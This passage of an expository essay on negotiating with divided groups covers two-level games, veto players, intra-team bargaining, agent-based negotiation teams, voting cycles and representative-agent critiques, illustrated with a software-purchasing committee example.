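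A unitary model can also explain the package once its terms are known. On that reading, Germany accepted a stimulus it disliked because it wanted lower American oil imports even more, and the others made similar trades. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Bonn Summit and the road to globalisation* describes the talks as a struggle by Carter and the British prime minister, James Callaghan, against Schmidt's resistance. The private arguments of German officials and the American requests for more foreign pressure fit the unitary reading badly. But Putnam admits that it is hard to know what the governments would have done without a summit, and he and Nicholas Bayne, in a passage quoted by Engelsberg Ideas, described Bonn as a rare and perhaps unique case of economic coordination.

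The Bonn episode also does not show that negotiators must understand each other's divisions to reach a deal. Putnam reports that the negotiators were usually wrong about politics in the other countries, and that most American officials did not understand Schmidt's strategy. Bonn is better evidence that internal divisions affected the outcome than that anyone benefited from modelling them. The deal's economic merits are a separate matter and remain disputed. Bayne and Putnam recount in *The G-7 Summit Comes of Age* that the summit countries turned to a more austere strategy after the second oil shock.

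### Broken promises and lost votes

The governments at Bonn took few precautions against cheating. Their agreement did not make one country's promise conditional on another's or fix the order in which they had to act. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter decided to free oil prices, and nearly two years before his decision took effect. Almost nobody on either side of the argument in his administration treated the American promise as irrelevant, although Carter should have been strongly tempted to do nothing if governments break their word whenever it pays.

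The other governments worried about involuntary defection, since they thought Carter meant what he said but were unsure that he could deliver it. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit and explained his political problems to Schmidt at length. According to Putnam, this persuaded Schmidt that Carter could not free prices immediately but could do so by 1981. In April 1979, with opponents in Congress still blocking the change, Carter chose to lift the controls gradually by administrative action. Domestic prices were to reach world levels by October 1981, somewhat later than he had promised. A foreign government that assumed Congress had to approve the change might have dismissed the promise.

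How a negotiator should protect a deal depends on whether the risk is cheating or a failed vote. Holding back part of the payment or acting in stages helps against cheating but does little to win a vote. If the danger is a failed vote, the negotiator can ask for ratification before spending money, or change the terms that the pivotal member dislikes. Uncertainty about ratification also makes an agreement worth less to the negotiator, who may demand more in return for accepting the risk.

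The United States encountered this problem in March 2003, when the Turkish parliament voted down an agreement that would have let 62,000 American troops cross Turkey to open a northern front in Iraq. Kibris (2010) recounts in *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* that Turkey had already prepared its ports and that ships carrying 35,000 American soldiers were waiting off the coast. The month before, parliament had passed a resolution allowing advance guards to modernize Turkish bases, which misled both sides about the coming vote.

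Such failures are puzzling, because a government ought to know its own legislature well enough to avoid them. In 1996 the political scientist Keisuke Iida published a formal model in which incomplete information about members' preferences is crucial to explaining them. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, describes the model as a game in which two countries divide a fixed sum. Each member of a group that must ratify the deal requires some minimum share for their country. Since these minimums lie along one line, the outcome of a majority vote depends on the median member's minimum. Negotiators who know that minimum have no reason to agree on a division that will fail, but those who don't may sign one that gives the country less than the median member requires.

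An example, with numbers not taken from Iida, shows why even a careful negotiator may lose a vote. A supplier and a buyer are dividing 100 units, and each gets nothing if the deal fails. The buyer's pivotal committee member requires at least 40 units with probability p, and at least 60 otherwise. If the supplier offers 60, the committee always ratifies and the supplier keeps 40. If it offers 40, it keeps 60 with probability p, for an expected gain of 60p. The lower offer is therefore better on average when p is greater than two-thirds. If p is 80 percent, the supplier expects 48 from the lower offer and loses the vote one time in five. It can lose despite knowing the rule and the odds, so a failed vote does not always mean that its model of the partner was wrong.

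The supplier might try to avoid the gamble by asking what the committee would accept. Iida's model includes some communication, but Kibris points out that it does not let members misrepresent their preferences. In her own model, a domestic executive bargains with a foreign one and needs the approval of a third party, and only that party knows its own preferences. All messages are public. She finds that, under certain assumptions, the messages convey no information. The example above shows why, since a committee that would settle for 40 has an incentive to claim that it needs 60.

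Kibris thinks her analysis applies beyond governments, to lawyers who settle cases for clients and executives who negotiate mergers that shareholders must approve. The 2001 merger between Hewlett-Packard and Compaq nearly failed because important shareholders disliked the terms. A representative who says confidently that their side will accept a deal may therefore be mistaken, even if they are being honest.

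### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis extended this way of thinking to political systems in general. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a *veto player* as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required for a policy decision. A constitution may create veto players, such as a president and two legislative chambers. In parliamentary systems, they include the parties in a coalition government. This definition lets researchers compare political systems that otherwise have little in common.

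In the buying committee, each of the three departments is likewise a veto player under unanimity. Under majority rule no single department is, and the committee as a whole is one collective veto player. Suppose the firm adds a chief executive who must also sign, and who accepts only offers that benefit the three departments in total. She would accept A, with a total gain of 9, and C, with a total gain of 6, but would refuse B, with a total loss of 3. The committee's majority would pass B and C, so only C would get both approvals. The average gain helps predict this firm's decision because the chief executive bases her veto on it, but the supplier still cannot use it in place of the committee's vote.

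Tsebelis illustrates the win-set with three legislators who must settle the defence and social security budgets by majority vote. Each has an ideal combination and likes other combinations less the further they are from it. Tsebelis plots one budget on each axis of a graph and draws a circle around each legislator's ideal point that passes through the existing combination of budgets. Each legislator prefers any proposal inside his own circle to the existing budgets, so a proposal passes if it falls inside at least two circles. Unless the ideal points lie on a straight line, some proposal can defeat the existing budgets. Under unanimity, a proposal would have to fall inside all three circles, which is impossible if the existing combination lies within the triangle formed by the ideal points.

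Tsebelis finds that large changes become harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as each collective veto player becomes more united. The last result agrees with Putnam's example of the two agreements, since a divided group contains more possible majorities for an outsider to win over. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) adds an *agenda setter*, who makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the others. A supplier who sets the agenda can choose the most profitable offer in the buyer's win-set. It can choose between B and C when only the committee must approve, but has no choice once the chief executive must also sign.

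An important advantage of modelling the ratification rule is that the group need not have consistent preferences. Tsebelis says that a collective agenda setter's preferences are not well defined, because majority preferences can run in a circle. Such a group can still have a win-set, because its members compare each offer only with the existing arrangement. For the same reason, the win-set often does not identify a single outcome.

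The supplier also has to find all the veto players. Koenig and Finke (2007) describe how 25 European governments agreed on a modest reform of the European Union, which French and Dutch voters then rejected. The voters in those two countries were therefore veto players, as was every government. There may be further layers that an outsider doesn't know about. When the European Community negotiated over farm trade, each member government had to consent, and a coalition government might need support from each of its parties. Putnam accepts that adding further levels eventually stops being worthwhile. An outsider who stops there treats the lowest-level groups as single agents, so the two-level view also relies on unitary models.

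### Objections and refinements

Putnam called the two-level game a metaphor and wrote that "Metaphors are not theories". He hoped that others would supply the algebra, and Iida, Kibris and others have since done some of that work. Their models avoid the vagueness critics objected to, but often by simplifying the negotiation. Humphreys objects that most of these models let negotiators choose only among points along one line, and assume that members never reject an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one.

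The second assumption affects how an outsider calculates the win-set. Offer C gives each department 2 units more than no deal. Suppose the members expect that, if they refuse it, there is a 60 percent chance that the supplier will return with an offer worth 4 units to each, and that it will otherwise walk away. Refusing C is then worth 2.4 units on average, so all three vote against an offer that the formula places in the win-set under every rule. Putnam acknowledges this possibility in a footnote but leaves it out of his analysis. A negotiator can allow for it by comparing each offer with what members expect after a rejection, instead of with no deal, although those expectations may be harder to estimate. Humphreys models a case in which the ratifier prefers every possible agreement to no deal. The win-set then includes every possible agreement, but the need for ratification can still change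 the terms because the ratifier can hold out for a later offer.

Another objection is that the representative may have preferences of her own, in which case an offer needs her approval before her members see it. Later in the article, Putnam drops his assumption that the representative is neutral and cites Woodrow Wilson's handling of the Versailles Treaty. Perhaps 80 percent of the American public and the Senate would have supported the treaty with certain reservations, and Britain and France would have accepted them, but Wilson refused. In the committee example, B passes by majority vote, but if the firm sends someone from legal to negotiate, she may never bring it back to the committee.

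In *The Six-Party Talks*, Roesch considers Putnam's account of domestic ratification underdeveloped and adds ideas from principal-agent theory, which studies how people control those who act for them. He gives the government and the domestic group it answers to separate win-sets, and calls their overlap the "domestic win-set". If a foreign offer suits the government but not the group, the government will try to get around the group, and if it fails, an involuntary defection occurs. Roesch applies the idea to American and North Korean policy on North Korea's nuclear weapons from 1994 to 2008. He finds that changes in what the domestic groups would accept, and in which groups mattered, were crucial to the fate of several agreements. An outsider who calculated each side's win-set only once, at the start, would have missed those changes.

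If a leader can get around the members, the outsider faces the opposite problem and may pass up deals because of a constraint that does not bind. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of presidents and arms control, notes that even democratic leaders can avoid domestic constraints by making deals with other elites. The written rule is therefore only a starting point for finding out whose approval the representative needs.

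The framework is appealing partly because it assumes so little. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, observes that explanations based on veto players are initially plausible because they follow from the idea that legislators act on their interests. But an analyst who knows only that a deal failed can always suppose that someone with a veto disliked it. To test the framework, the analyst has to identify the members, their preferences and the ratification rule before the vote.

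Even then, the calculation assumes that members' preferences and options stay the same while their representatives talk, and Putnam does not believe they always do. Foreign pressure can change minds at home or produce a backlash, and a package deal can offer members something they could not have obtained by themselves. In such cases, he argues, an analyst cannot work out the domestic result first and then use it to analyze the negotiation.

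## The view that the other side is itself a negotiation

A supplier may know who sits on a buying committee, what each member thinks of an offer and how many votes it needs to pass, and still misjudge the result, because the members keep bargaining with each other during the talks. People who hold the third view think this is normal. They believe a buyer's members are still working out its position, partly in response to the supplier, so even a correct list of their preferences can soon be out of date.

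### Bargaining inside an organization

This view grew out of research on labour relations. In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), Walton and McKersie divided negotiation into four activities. The first two are now familiar from negotiation courses. In *distributive bargaining*, the sides compete over shares, and in *integrative bargaining*, they look for solutions that benefit both. The third, *attitudinal structuring*, is the negotiators' effort to manage their relationship. The fourth, *intraorganizational bargaining*, is the negotiation within each side. McKersie told MIT Sloan that the last two were probably where he and Walton "really plowed new ground". According to Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club*, the book relies heavily on descriptions of actual labour negotiations, though one chapter applies the theory to the Cuban missile crisis and to civil rights.

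Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015), in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management*, quote Walton and McKersie's point that an organization's members may disagree about priorities, the minimum acceptable deal, or the kind of relationship to have with the other side. The table of gains for the committee of three can record the first two but may miss the third. For example, engineering may want to work closely with the supplier's staff while legal wants to keep them at a distance, and the terms of the contract may not mention this disagreement.

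John Dunlop, a labour economist and American secretary of labour in the 1970s, is often credited with the remark that a deal between two sides takes three agreements, one across the table and one within each side. Putnam's basic model also has three agreements, but each side's members only vote yes or no at the end. Walton and McKersie treat reaching the internal agreements as bargaining in its own right.

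A group's members hold their negotiator to account, and she tries to bring their expectations closer to what she can get. Suppose a union's members expect a raise of 8 percent, the employer can pay at most 5, and a strike would probably end in a raise of 4. Since 5 percent is more than they would probably get by striking, the formula for the win-set counts every member as a yes vote. But members who expected 8 may feel betrayed by their negotiator and vote no. If she persuades them during the talks that nobody could have got more than 5, they may ratify the offer, though neither its terms nor the likely result of a strike has changed.

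*Intraorganizational bargaining*, a study of simulated talks between teachers and a school board, classifies the tactics a negotiator uses with her own side partly by the kind of expectation they address. Some address what members expect from the deal, as in the example of the raise. Others address how members expect their negotiator to behave, and these can win votes without changing the contract.

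Sebenius (2012), in *Level II Negotiations*, retells a story he heard from a prominent labour negotiator. The union's negotiator and management's both knew from the start what terms were feasible, but they thought a quick agreement would make the union's members suspect a sellout. So they shut themselves in a room from mid-afternoon until the early hours, where they ate and drank well and occasionally shouted and banged on the table so that people outside would hear. When they came out looking exhausted, Sebenius writes, the agreement had a far better chance of acceptance. He offers no figures, and the story comes from one of the people who staged the talks. If it is accurate, the members' votes depended on how hard the talks seemed to have been, which a utility function for contracts would not include.

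Some organizations try to settle their differences before they meet the other side. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reengineering Negotiations* recommends internal talks beforehand to agree on the organization's best alternatives to a deal and on what its negotiator may promise. A buyer that follows this advice should be easier to predict, at least until the supplier raises something the buyer's members have not discussed.

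Positions also change because people leave. Lipsky and colleagues describe a federal agency whose deputy counsel promoted ways of resolving disputes outside the courts. Some of the agency's managers saw her policies as a way to second-guess their decisions, and the fight ended with her departure, which weakened the agency's commitment to the policies. An outsider who had worked out the agency's preferences while she was there would probably have had to work them out again after she left.

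### Trading votes inside the committee

Members can also pay for each other's votes. In the committee of three, finance could get offer A approved unanimously by compensating both other departments, but under majority rule it needs only one. A is worth +12 to finance and −1 to engineering. Assume again that the departments can transfer these points, for example by moving money between their budgets. If finance gives engineering 2 points, finance still gains 10, engineering gains 1, and A passes 2 to 1 over legal's objection.

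The supplier could have won the same vote with extra technical support for engineering. But if finance was willing to pay, the supplier would have given away something the committee was about to provide for itself. A supplier that sees a department holding out therefore has reason to wait a little before improving the offer, in case another department wins over the holdout first.

Payments can also block an offer. Under B, finance and engineering gain 1 point each and legal loses 5, so B passes if nobody pays anyone. Legal would do better by paying engineering 2 points to vote no. Engineering then gets 2 instead of 1, legal loses 2 instead of 5, and B fails. Finance gains only 1 from B, so legal can outbid it. Legal would have less success against A, under which it loses 2. It could offer engineering up to 2 points for a no vote, but finance would then have to pay a little more than 3 for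 a yes and would still be almost 9 ahead.

| Offer | Total gain | Majority vote without payments | Majority vote with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | fails | passes |
| B | −3 | passes | fails |
| C | +6 | passes | passes |

Payments align the committee's votes with the average gain, as they do under unanimity. A supplier who calculated the win-set from the original gains would be wrong about both A and B. Internal bargaining can therefore make a unitary model more accurate, though it can also make it less accurate.

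How often it does so depends on whether members can strike such bargains and trust each other to keep them. Engineering may doubt that finance will move the money once the vote is over. Departments that cannot pay in cash may trade favours, such as support for a hiring request, but perhaps none has a favour of the right size. The departments also have to agree on a price. Engineering gains from any payment above 1, and finance gains from paying anything below 12, so the two could still be haggling when the supplier's offer expires. Sebenius notes that small factions are notorious for blocking generally beneficial trade agreements even when someone offers to compensate them.

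### What the representative wants for herself

The negotiator has her own interests in the result. Lipsky and colleagues observe that nearly every course on collective bargaining spends considerable time on how union leaders' interests differ from their members'. Sebenius gives a business example, in which an entrenched management blocks a merger that is expected to bring shareholders large benefits.

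A representative's interests can affect an offer's chances even when she has no vote. Suppose the buying firm's purchasing manager earns a bonus for the discounts she obtains. The supplier can quote a higher list price and then discount it to the price it wanted. Finance, engineering and legal get the same deal as before, so the win-set is unchanged. But the manager now has a reason to argue for the contract, and the committee may hear about its merits mainly from her.

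A negotiator may also want a deal more than the people she represents do. The American ambassador Stuart Eizenstat negotiated with Count Otto Lambsdorff of Germany over compensation for people whom the Nazis and German firms had used as slave labour. The two had known each other for about 25 years and told each other what their own sides were demanding. Sebenius quotes Eizenstat's account that when German companies were not offering enough money, Lambsdorff suggested that President Clinton write to Chancellor Schröder. Eizenstat credits the letter with unlocking a lot of money. Lambsdorff had, in effect, advised the other side on how to put pressure on his own, which Sebenius calls a tacit coalition between the two negotiators against opponents on one negotiator's own side.

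### Helping the other side with its opponents

Sebenius thinks most advice on negotiation leaves each side to deal with its own internal opposition. He advises negotiators to find out whom their counterpart has to persuade and then help her persuade them, because a deal she cannot get approved is no use to anyone.

The negotiation writer William Ury suggests helping the counterpart write the speech she will use to present the deal to her own side. The negotiator lists the people who will hear it, the criticisms they are likely to make and the best answers. Ury's example is Kennedy's pledge during the Cuban missile crisis not to invade Cuba. Kennedy did not intend to invade, so the promise was easy to make, but it let Khrushchev tell the communist world that he had protected the Cuban revolution. A software supplier might give the head of finance a page of answers to the objections that engineering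 is likely to raise against offer A.

Sebenius's most detailed case is the reunification of Germany after the fall of the Berlin Wall. President George H. W. Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, wanted a united Germany inside NATO, the Western military alliance. The Soviet Union could obstruct this because it had almost 400,000 troops in East Germany and legal rights dating from the end of the Second World War. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, were increasingly willing to accept the plan, but the KGB, the Politburo (the Communist Party's top committee), conservative politicians and much of the military thought the two men were conceding far too much.

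The Americans began by avoiding anything that would help Gorbachev's opponents. Bush refused to celebrate when the Wall fell, although the American press criticized him for it, and he later told Gorbachev that he had held back to avoid making things harder for him. Baker's team then gathered security, political and economic steps into a package they called the "nine assurances". The West had already planned to take all of these steps, but presenting them together gave Gorbachev a way to explain at home what the Soviet Union was getting.

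At a White House meeting, Gorbachev agreed that a united Germany could choose its own alliance, which in practice meant NATO. Weeks later, in Berlin, Shevardnadze read out a long statement that took this back. Baker answered firmly but did not force the issue. He sent an aide, Dennis Ross, to ask Shevardnadze's assistant, Sergei Tarasenko, what had happened. Ross learned that the Politburo had prepared the statement and that the Soviet position could not change until after the coming Party Congress.

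Bush and Baker decided to give the reformers something to use at the congress. They drafted a 22-paragraph declaration that presented NATO as more of a political alliance and less of a military one. To stop officials from weakening it, Bush sent it to other heads of government only days before their summit in London, and only leaders and foreign ministers negotiated the text. Baker also sent Shevardnadze a draft in advance so he could prepare his case before his opponents attacked. After the congress, Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviet decisions on Germany would have been very difficult without the declaration.

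The other views would have made the Berlin meeting harder to interpret. A negotiator who pictured the Soviet Union as one person would have seen a broken promise and might have retaliated. One who recalculated the win-set that day might have concluded that it no longer included a united Germany in NATO. Baker treated the statement as part of an unfinished argument among Soviet leaders.

A supporter of the two-level view could answer that the declaration on NATO was simply a concession, and that a better offer won more support. That explains part of what happened, but not the nine assurances, which contained only things the West had already planned to do, or the value of seeing a draft early. However, the evidence that the assurances and the early draft mattered comes largely from the memoirs and later remarks of Baker, Ross and their colleague Robert Zoellick, who had reason to think well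 of their own diplomacy. Ross also says that other American actions aimed to convince the Soviets that resistance would be futile. Sebenius acknowledges these actions and leaves the question of when helping the other side works to later research.

Such help can also go wrong. During an unofficial effort to draft an Israeli-Palestinian peace deal, known as the Geneva Accord, an Israeli participant tried to reassure Israelis by saying that the Palestinians had given up the right of return. Palestinians heard this too, and denials followed almost at once. The claim damaged the initiative's chances of wider support. Sebenius also cites Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's study of a series of international crises, which found that leaders seldom tried to assess the other side's internal politics and "did pretty miserably" when they did try.

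### Teams with internal conflicts

An experimenter can create disagreement inside a team and measure its effect, whereas nobody can rerun the talks over Germany with a united Soviet leadership. The organizational researcher Nir Halevy ran such an experiment in 2008 with 80 four-person teams that negotiated with each other, giving subgroups within a team conflicting interests. Conflict between the subgroups made teams do worse in the negotiation with the other team. Halevy also tried to explain this by how group members' motives shape the way they handle information.

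Halevy's finding complicates Putnam's point that a divided group can be easier to reach a deal with, but the two are compatible. A team may reach an agreement and still get poor terms, and an opponent might welcome both. The effect may be smaller for a committee that only ratifies, because it leaves the bargaining to its representative, whereas Halevy's teams did their own.

A side can have several negotiators without being divided. *Tasks for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments by Leigh Thompson and others in which the two sides reached better joint results when at least one of them was a team. This seems to be partly because people exchange more information when a team is present. The review also cites work by Behfar and others on problems in human teams, including conflicting interests and confusion over who has the right to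 decide. Their remedies include negotiating within the team and defining those rights clearly.

### Teams of software agents

Before language models could negotiate, computer scientists had written programs that exchanged offers according to fixed formulas. Most of this work treated each party as an individual. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues wanted programs that could represent a group, such as friends booking a holiday together who disagree about price and comfort. They reject having everyone report their preferences to a central program that combines them into a single utility function, because people may not want to reveal so much and each friend has a reason to exaggerate.

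They let the members decide together during the talks instead. In most of their designs, each member starts with high demands and lowers them as the deadline approaches. The least that a member will accept at time t is

s(t) = 1 − (1 − r)(t/T)^(1/β)

Here 1 is the value of the member's ideal deal, r is the member's reservation value, T is the deadline, and β sets how fast the member concedes. If β is 1, demands fall at a steady rate. If β is smaller, the member gives up little until late in the talks.

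An example, with numbers that are not the researchers' own, shows how this affects a forecast. Three members each have a reservation value of 0 and lower their demands from 1 to 0 at a steady rate. An offer is worth 0.8 to the first, 0.6 to the second and 0.3 to the third. All three prefer it to no deal, so it belongs to the win-set under any rule. But the first member will not accept it until 20 percent of the time has passed, the second until 40 percent and the third until 70 percent. If the opponent makes the offer early and then drops it, the team will have refused something it would have accepted later. The team would accept the offer at 40 percent of the time under majority rule and at 70 percent under unanimity, although the members' utility functions are the same.

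*Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2016) compares four ways for a team to make decisions.

| Strategy | Accepting the opponent's offer | Making an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | One member decides | The same member decides |
| Majority voting | More than half must accept | Members propose offers, and the one that most members find acceptable goes out |
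| Borda voting | All must accept | Members rank the proposals, and the one with the most points goes out |
| Unanimity with a mediator | All must accept | A mediator builds the offer one term at a time |

In Borda voting, a member who ranks three proposals gives 2 points to the best, 1 to the next and none to the last. If the committee of three voted this way on A, B and C, the totals would be 5 points for C, 3 for A and 1 for B. Like a majority vote, the count doesn't reflect how much finance gains from A.

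*Reaching Unanimous Agreements within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) describes the mediator in the last strategy, a program that the team trusts. Before the talks, each member may give up a say over terms that matter little to them. To build an offer, the mediator takes one term at a time and asks the members what they need. If three friends want discounts of 10, 20 and 30 percent at a hotel bar, it puts 30 percent in the offer. Members who are now satisfied stop making demands, and the mediator moves to the next term. Once everyone is satisfied, it sets the remaining terms to suit the hotel.

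In the version used to compare strategies, the mediator begins with the terms on which the opponent has conceded most, because it assumes that these matter least to the opponent. If a hotel concedes most on the discount early on, the team will ask for more discount first. The hotel's offers help set the team's agenda, even though the hotel does not know it is dealing with a team.

The method works only if all members want each term to move in the same direction. Every guest likes a larger discount, so the friend who asked for 10 percent is happy with 30. A firm could not use it if finance wanted a longer contract and legal wanted a shorter one. The friends disagree only about which terms matter most, so they are less divided than the committee.

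In the comparison, a team of three bargained with a hotel over price, cancellation fee, payment deadline and bar discount. One member gave the cancellation fee half of the total weight, while another gave it a tenth. Five programs from the 2010 and 2011 automated negotiation competitions played the hotel. Each team strategy faced each program ten times, with a limit of 180 seconds, and both sides scored zero if they did not agree. The table shows the average value to the team's members, where 1 is the best possible. The voting and mediated teams in the table conceded very slowly. The representative used the strategy of Agent K, which won the 2010 competition.

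| Opponent | Type | Representative | Majority | Borda | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAMCrazyHaggler | Competitor: in effect, take it or leave it | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| IAMHaggler | Competitor | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Agent K | Competitor | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | Matcher: returns concessions | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Agent Smith | Conceder | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

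The decision procedure made little difference against Agent Smith, as long as the members voted or used the mediator, because Agent Smith had conceded everything before these teams began to give way. Their patience left the hotel worse off. The product of the values for all the members and the opponent was 0.16 when a mediated team conceded somewhat faster against Agent Smith, compared with 0.04 when it conceded very slowly. The researchers suggest that a team hoping for a long relationship should concede sooner.

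Against Nice Tit-for-Tat, the same three people scored 0.72 with a mediator and 0.44 with majority voting. An opponent that knew all their utility functions but not how they made decisions could not have predicted the result. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues attribute the gap to the voting strategies not guaranteeing unanimity. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a single representative guarantees even less and did almost as well as the mediated team. The representative also used a prize-winning bargaining strategy, while the voters followed a simpler formula, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the team's procedure from the effect of its bargaining skill.

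IAMHaggler and Nice Tit-for-Tat both try to estimate the other party's preferences from its offers, and both assumed they were facing a single party when they were facing a team of three. The experiments did not include an opponent that knew about the team, so they could not measure how much that knowledge would have helped. The team members also kept the same utility functions throughout and could not pay each other, so the experiments left out the persuasion and vote trading that Walton, McKersie and Sebenius emphasize.

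## The view that a divided group may have no single preference to infer

The software teams' preferences stayed fixed, so an opponent could in principle have learned them all. Social choice theorists doubt that knowing these preferences would always tell the opponent what the team wants. Even if every member has a clear and settled ranking of the options, the group's majority decisions may not form a ranking.

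### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose an employer can afford one improvement to a union's contract: a raise, a shorter week or a better pension. The union has three factions of equal size.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger workers | Raise | Shorter week | Pension |
| Parents | Shorter week | Pension | Raise |
| Older workers | Pension | Raise | Shorter week |

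Younger and older workers vote for the raise over the shorter week, so the raise wins. Younger workers and parents vote for the shorter week over the pension, so the shorter week wins. A person with these two preferences would also choose the raise over the pension. But parents and older workers prefer the pension to the raise, so the pension wins that vote. No utility function can match all three results, because it would have to give the raise a higher number than the shorter week, the shorter week a higher number than the pension, and the pension a higher number than the raise.

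This pattern is called a *voting cycle*, or Condorcet's paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) recount in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* that scholars largely forgot it for nearly 150 years, until Duncan Black and the economist Kenneth Arrow revived it. If an employer asks which improvement the union wants most, each of the three factions has a different answer, and the union as a whole has none.

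Arrow showed that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and members may rank them in any order. He proved that no procedure can always produce a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
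- No single member's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting meets all three conditions, but as the union shows, its results can be inconsistent. A firm where one executive decides everything achieves consistency by giving up the last condition. Pettit's company, which votes reason by reason, gives up the first, since it can adopt a policy that every employee opposes. A group can also avoid inconsistency if its members' rankings follow a certain pattern. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, notes that Arrow's result no longer holds when preferences are single-peaked, as they were in the example about contract length.

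### The order of the votes

The software buying committee has a cycle too. Finance and legal would both choose offer A over offer B, since finance gains more from A and legal loses less. B beats no deal 2 to 1, and no deal beats A 2 to 1.

The firm's choice can then depend on the order of its votes. Suppose it first votes between two options, then between the winner and the remaining option.

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
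|---|---|---|
| A beats B | No deal beats A | No deal |
| No deal beats A | B beats no deal | B |
| B beats no deal | A beats B | A |

The case in the last row could easily happen in practice. A firm might first decide whether to buy the software at all, with B as the working proposal, and then decide which version to buy. It would end up with A, which it would have refused in a yes-or-no vote. A supplier could therefore sell A by asking for approval of B first and presenting A later as an alternative, as long as the firm does not hold a final vote on A.

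This assumes that members vote for the option they prefer at each stage. But engineering and legal may see that approving B will lead to A, which both like less than no deal. If both vote against B, the talks end. Engineering will have rejected an offer that benefits it, and a supplier who takes the vote at face value will conclude that engineering dislikes B.

If offer C is available, the cycle doesn't affect the outcome. C beats A 2 to 1 and beats both B and no deal unanimously, so it wins whatever the order of the votes. An option that beats every other one head-to-head is called a *Condorcet winner*. The cycle matters if C is unavailable, perhaps because the supplier would lose money on it.

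### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Economists have a similar problem when they model whole economies. Many of their models replace all consumers with one "representative individual" whose purchases equal everyone's combined purchases. Kirman argues that economists should abandon this device.

One of Kirman's objections is that people who each choose consistently can choose inconsistently as a group. They may together buy one collection of goods when they could have afforded a second, then buy the second when they could have afforded the first. Kirman and a colleague showed that this can happen even if everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income.

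A representative whose choices match the group's today may also respond differently from the group when conditions change. Kirman cites a model of a stock market in which a new rule on borrowing restricts only some investors. A representative built before the rule gives misleading predictions of the rule's effects, because the rule changes the group that the representative has to stand for. A supplier could make the same mistake by fitting a utility function to a firm's past purchases and using it to predict how the firm will respond to a change in a term that affects only the legal department.

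Kirman's most surprising objection is that the representative can make the same choices as the group and still, given two situations, prefer the one every member likes less. He credits the first numerical example to a 1984 paper by the economist Michael Jerison and explains the objection with a figure. The example below follows the same steps, but the numbers are not Kirman's. Ana and Ben each have $20 to spend on coffee and tea, and the prices change.

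| | Coffee costs $1, tea $2 | Coffee costs $2, tea $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana buys | 12 coffee, 4 tea | 4 coffee, 12 tea |
| Ben buys | 8 coffee, 6 tea | 2 coffee, 16 tea |
| Total | 20 coffee, 10 tea | 6 coffee, 28 tea |

1. At the first prices, Ana and Ben have the same budget but choose different amounts.
2. The prices change, and both choose again.
3. Suppose both are happier with what they buy at the second prices. Their purchases do not reveal this, because neither could have afforded their second choice at the first prices, or their first choice at the second prices.
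4. Now imagine a representative with $40 who buys the totals in the bottom row. The representative could not have afforded either total at the other prices, so these purchases do not reveal which total the representative prefers.
5. Kirman therefore can, and does, draw the representative's preferences so that the first total is better.

The representative buys exactly what Ana and Ben buy together. But an economist who relied on the representative's preferences would conclude that the price change had made Ana and Ben worse off, and both of them would disagree.

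The conflict can arise even when the representative matches the group's purchases at all prices and incomes, which is a much stricter test than matching them at two sets of prices. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) gives an example in which the price of a good doubles. The actual consumers need 75 percent more income to be as well off as before, while their representative needs only 12 percent more. The example is unusual in that it includes a good that people buy more of when its price rises. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5 percent of total income would remove the conflict, and in two examples with preferences common in macroeconomics, the gap was at most about 3.4 percent. Jerison concludes that it would be going too far to banish representative consumers from economics. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison,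 2023) gives conditions under which a representative's preferences are more likely to reflect a sensible view of the group's welfare.

A supplier mainly wants to know what a group will approve, but such a conflict could still mislead it. It might propose replacing one package with another that ranks higher in its model of the buyer, and ask for a higher price. If every member likes the new package less, they will all vote against paying more for it.

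Kirman also warns that a failed prediction is hard to interpret, because the economist may have misjudged the representative's preferences or no single person's preferences may fit the group. For example, American consumers' spending responds less to changes in income than a well-known theory predicts. Some economists explained this by giving their single consumer complicated ways of forecasting income. But another model produced the same weak response with people who all followed the theory and differed only in age. Similarly, a supplier puzzled by a committee's votes could keep attributing stranger preferences to the firm when the simpler explanation is that its members disagree.

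Some of this applies better to economies than to committees. In an economy, people buy different things for themselves and the economist adds up the purchases, while a committee chooses one contract for everyone. In a large population, variety among people can also make their combined behaviour more regular. If each person stops buying a product at a different price, total demand can fall smoothly even though every individual's demand drops suddenly. Kirman describes several results of this kind. Three department heads are probably too few for their differences to even out.

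### How alike the members have to be

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, consider shared outcomes as well as private ones. They ask when a group's utility function can be of the same type as its members' functions. If one number describes each member's attitude to risk, for example, can one number also describe the group's? They assume that the group's utility is a weighted average of its members' utilities. For shared outcomes, they find that every member's utility function must have this form:

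V(x; a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x)

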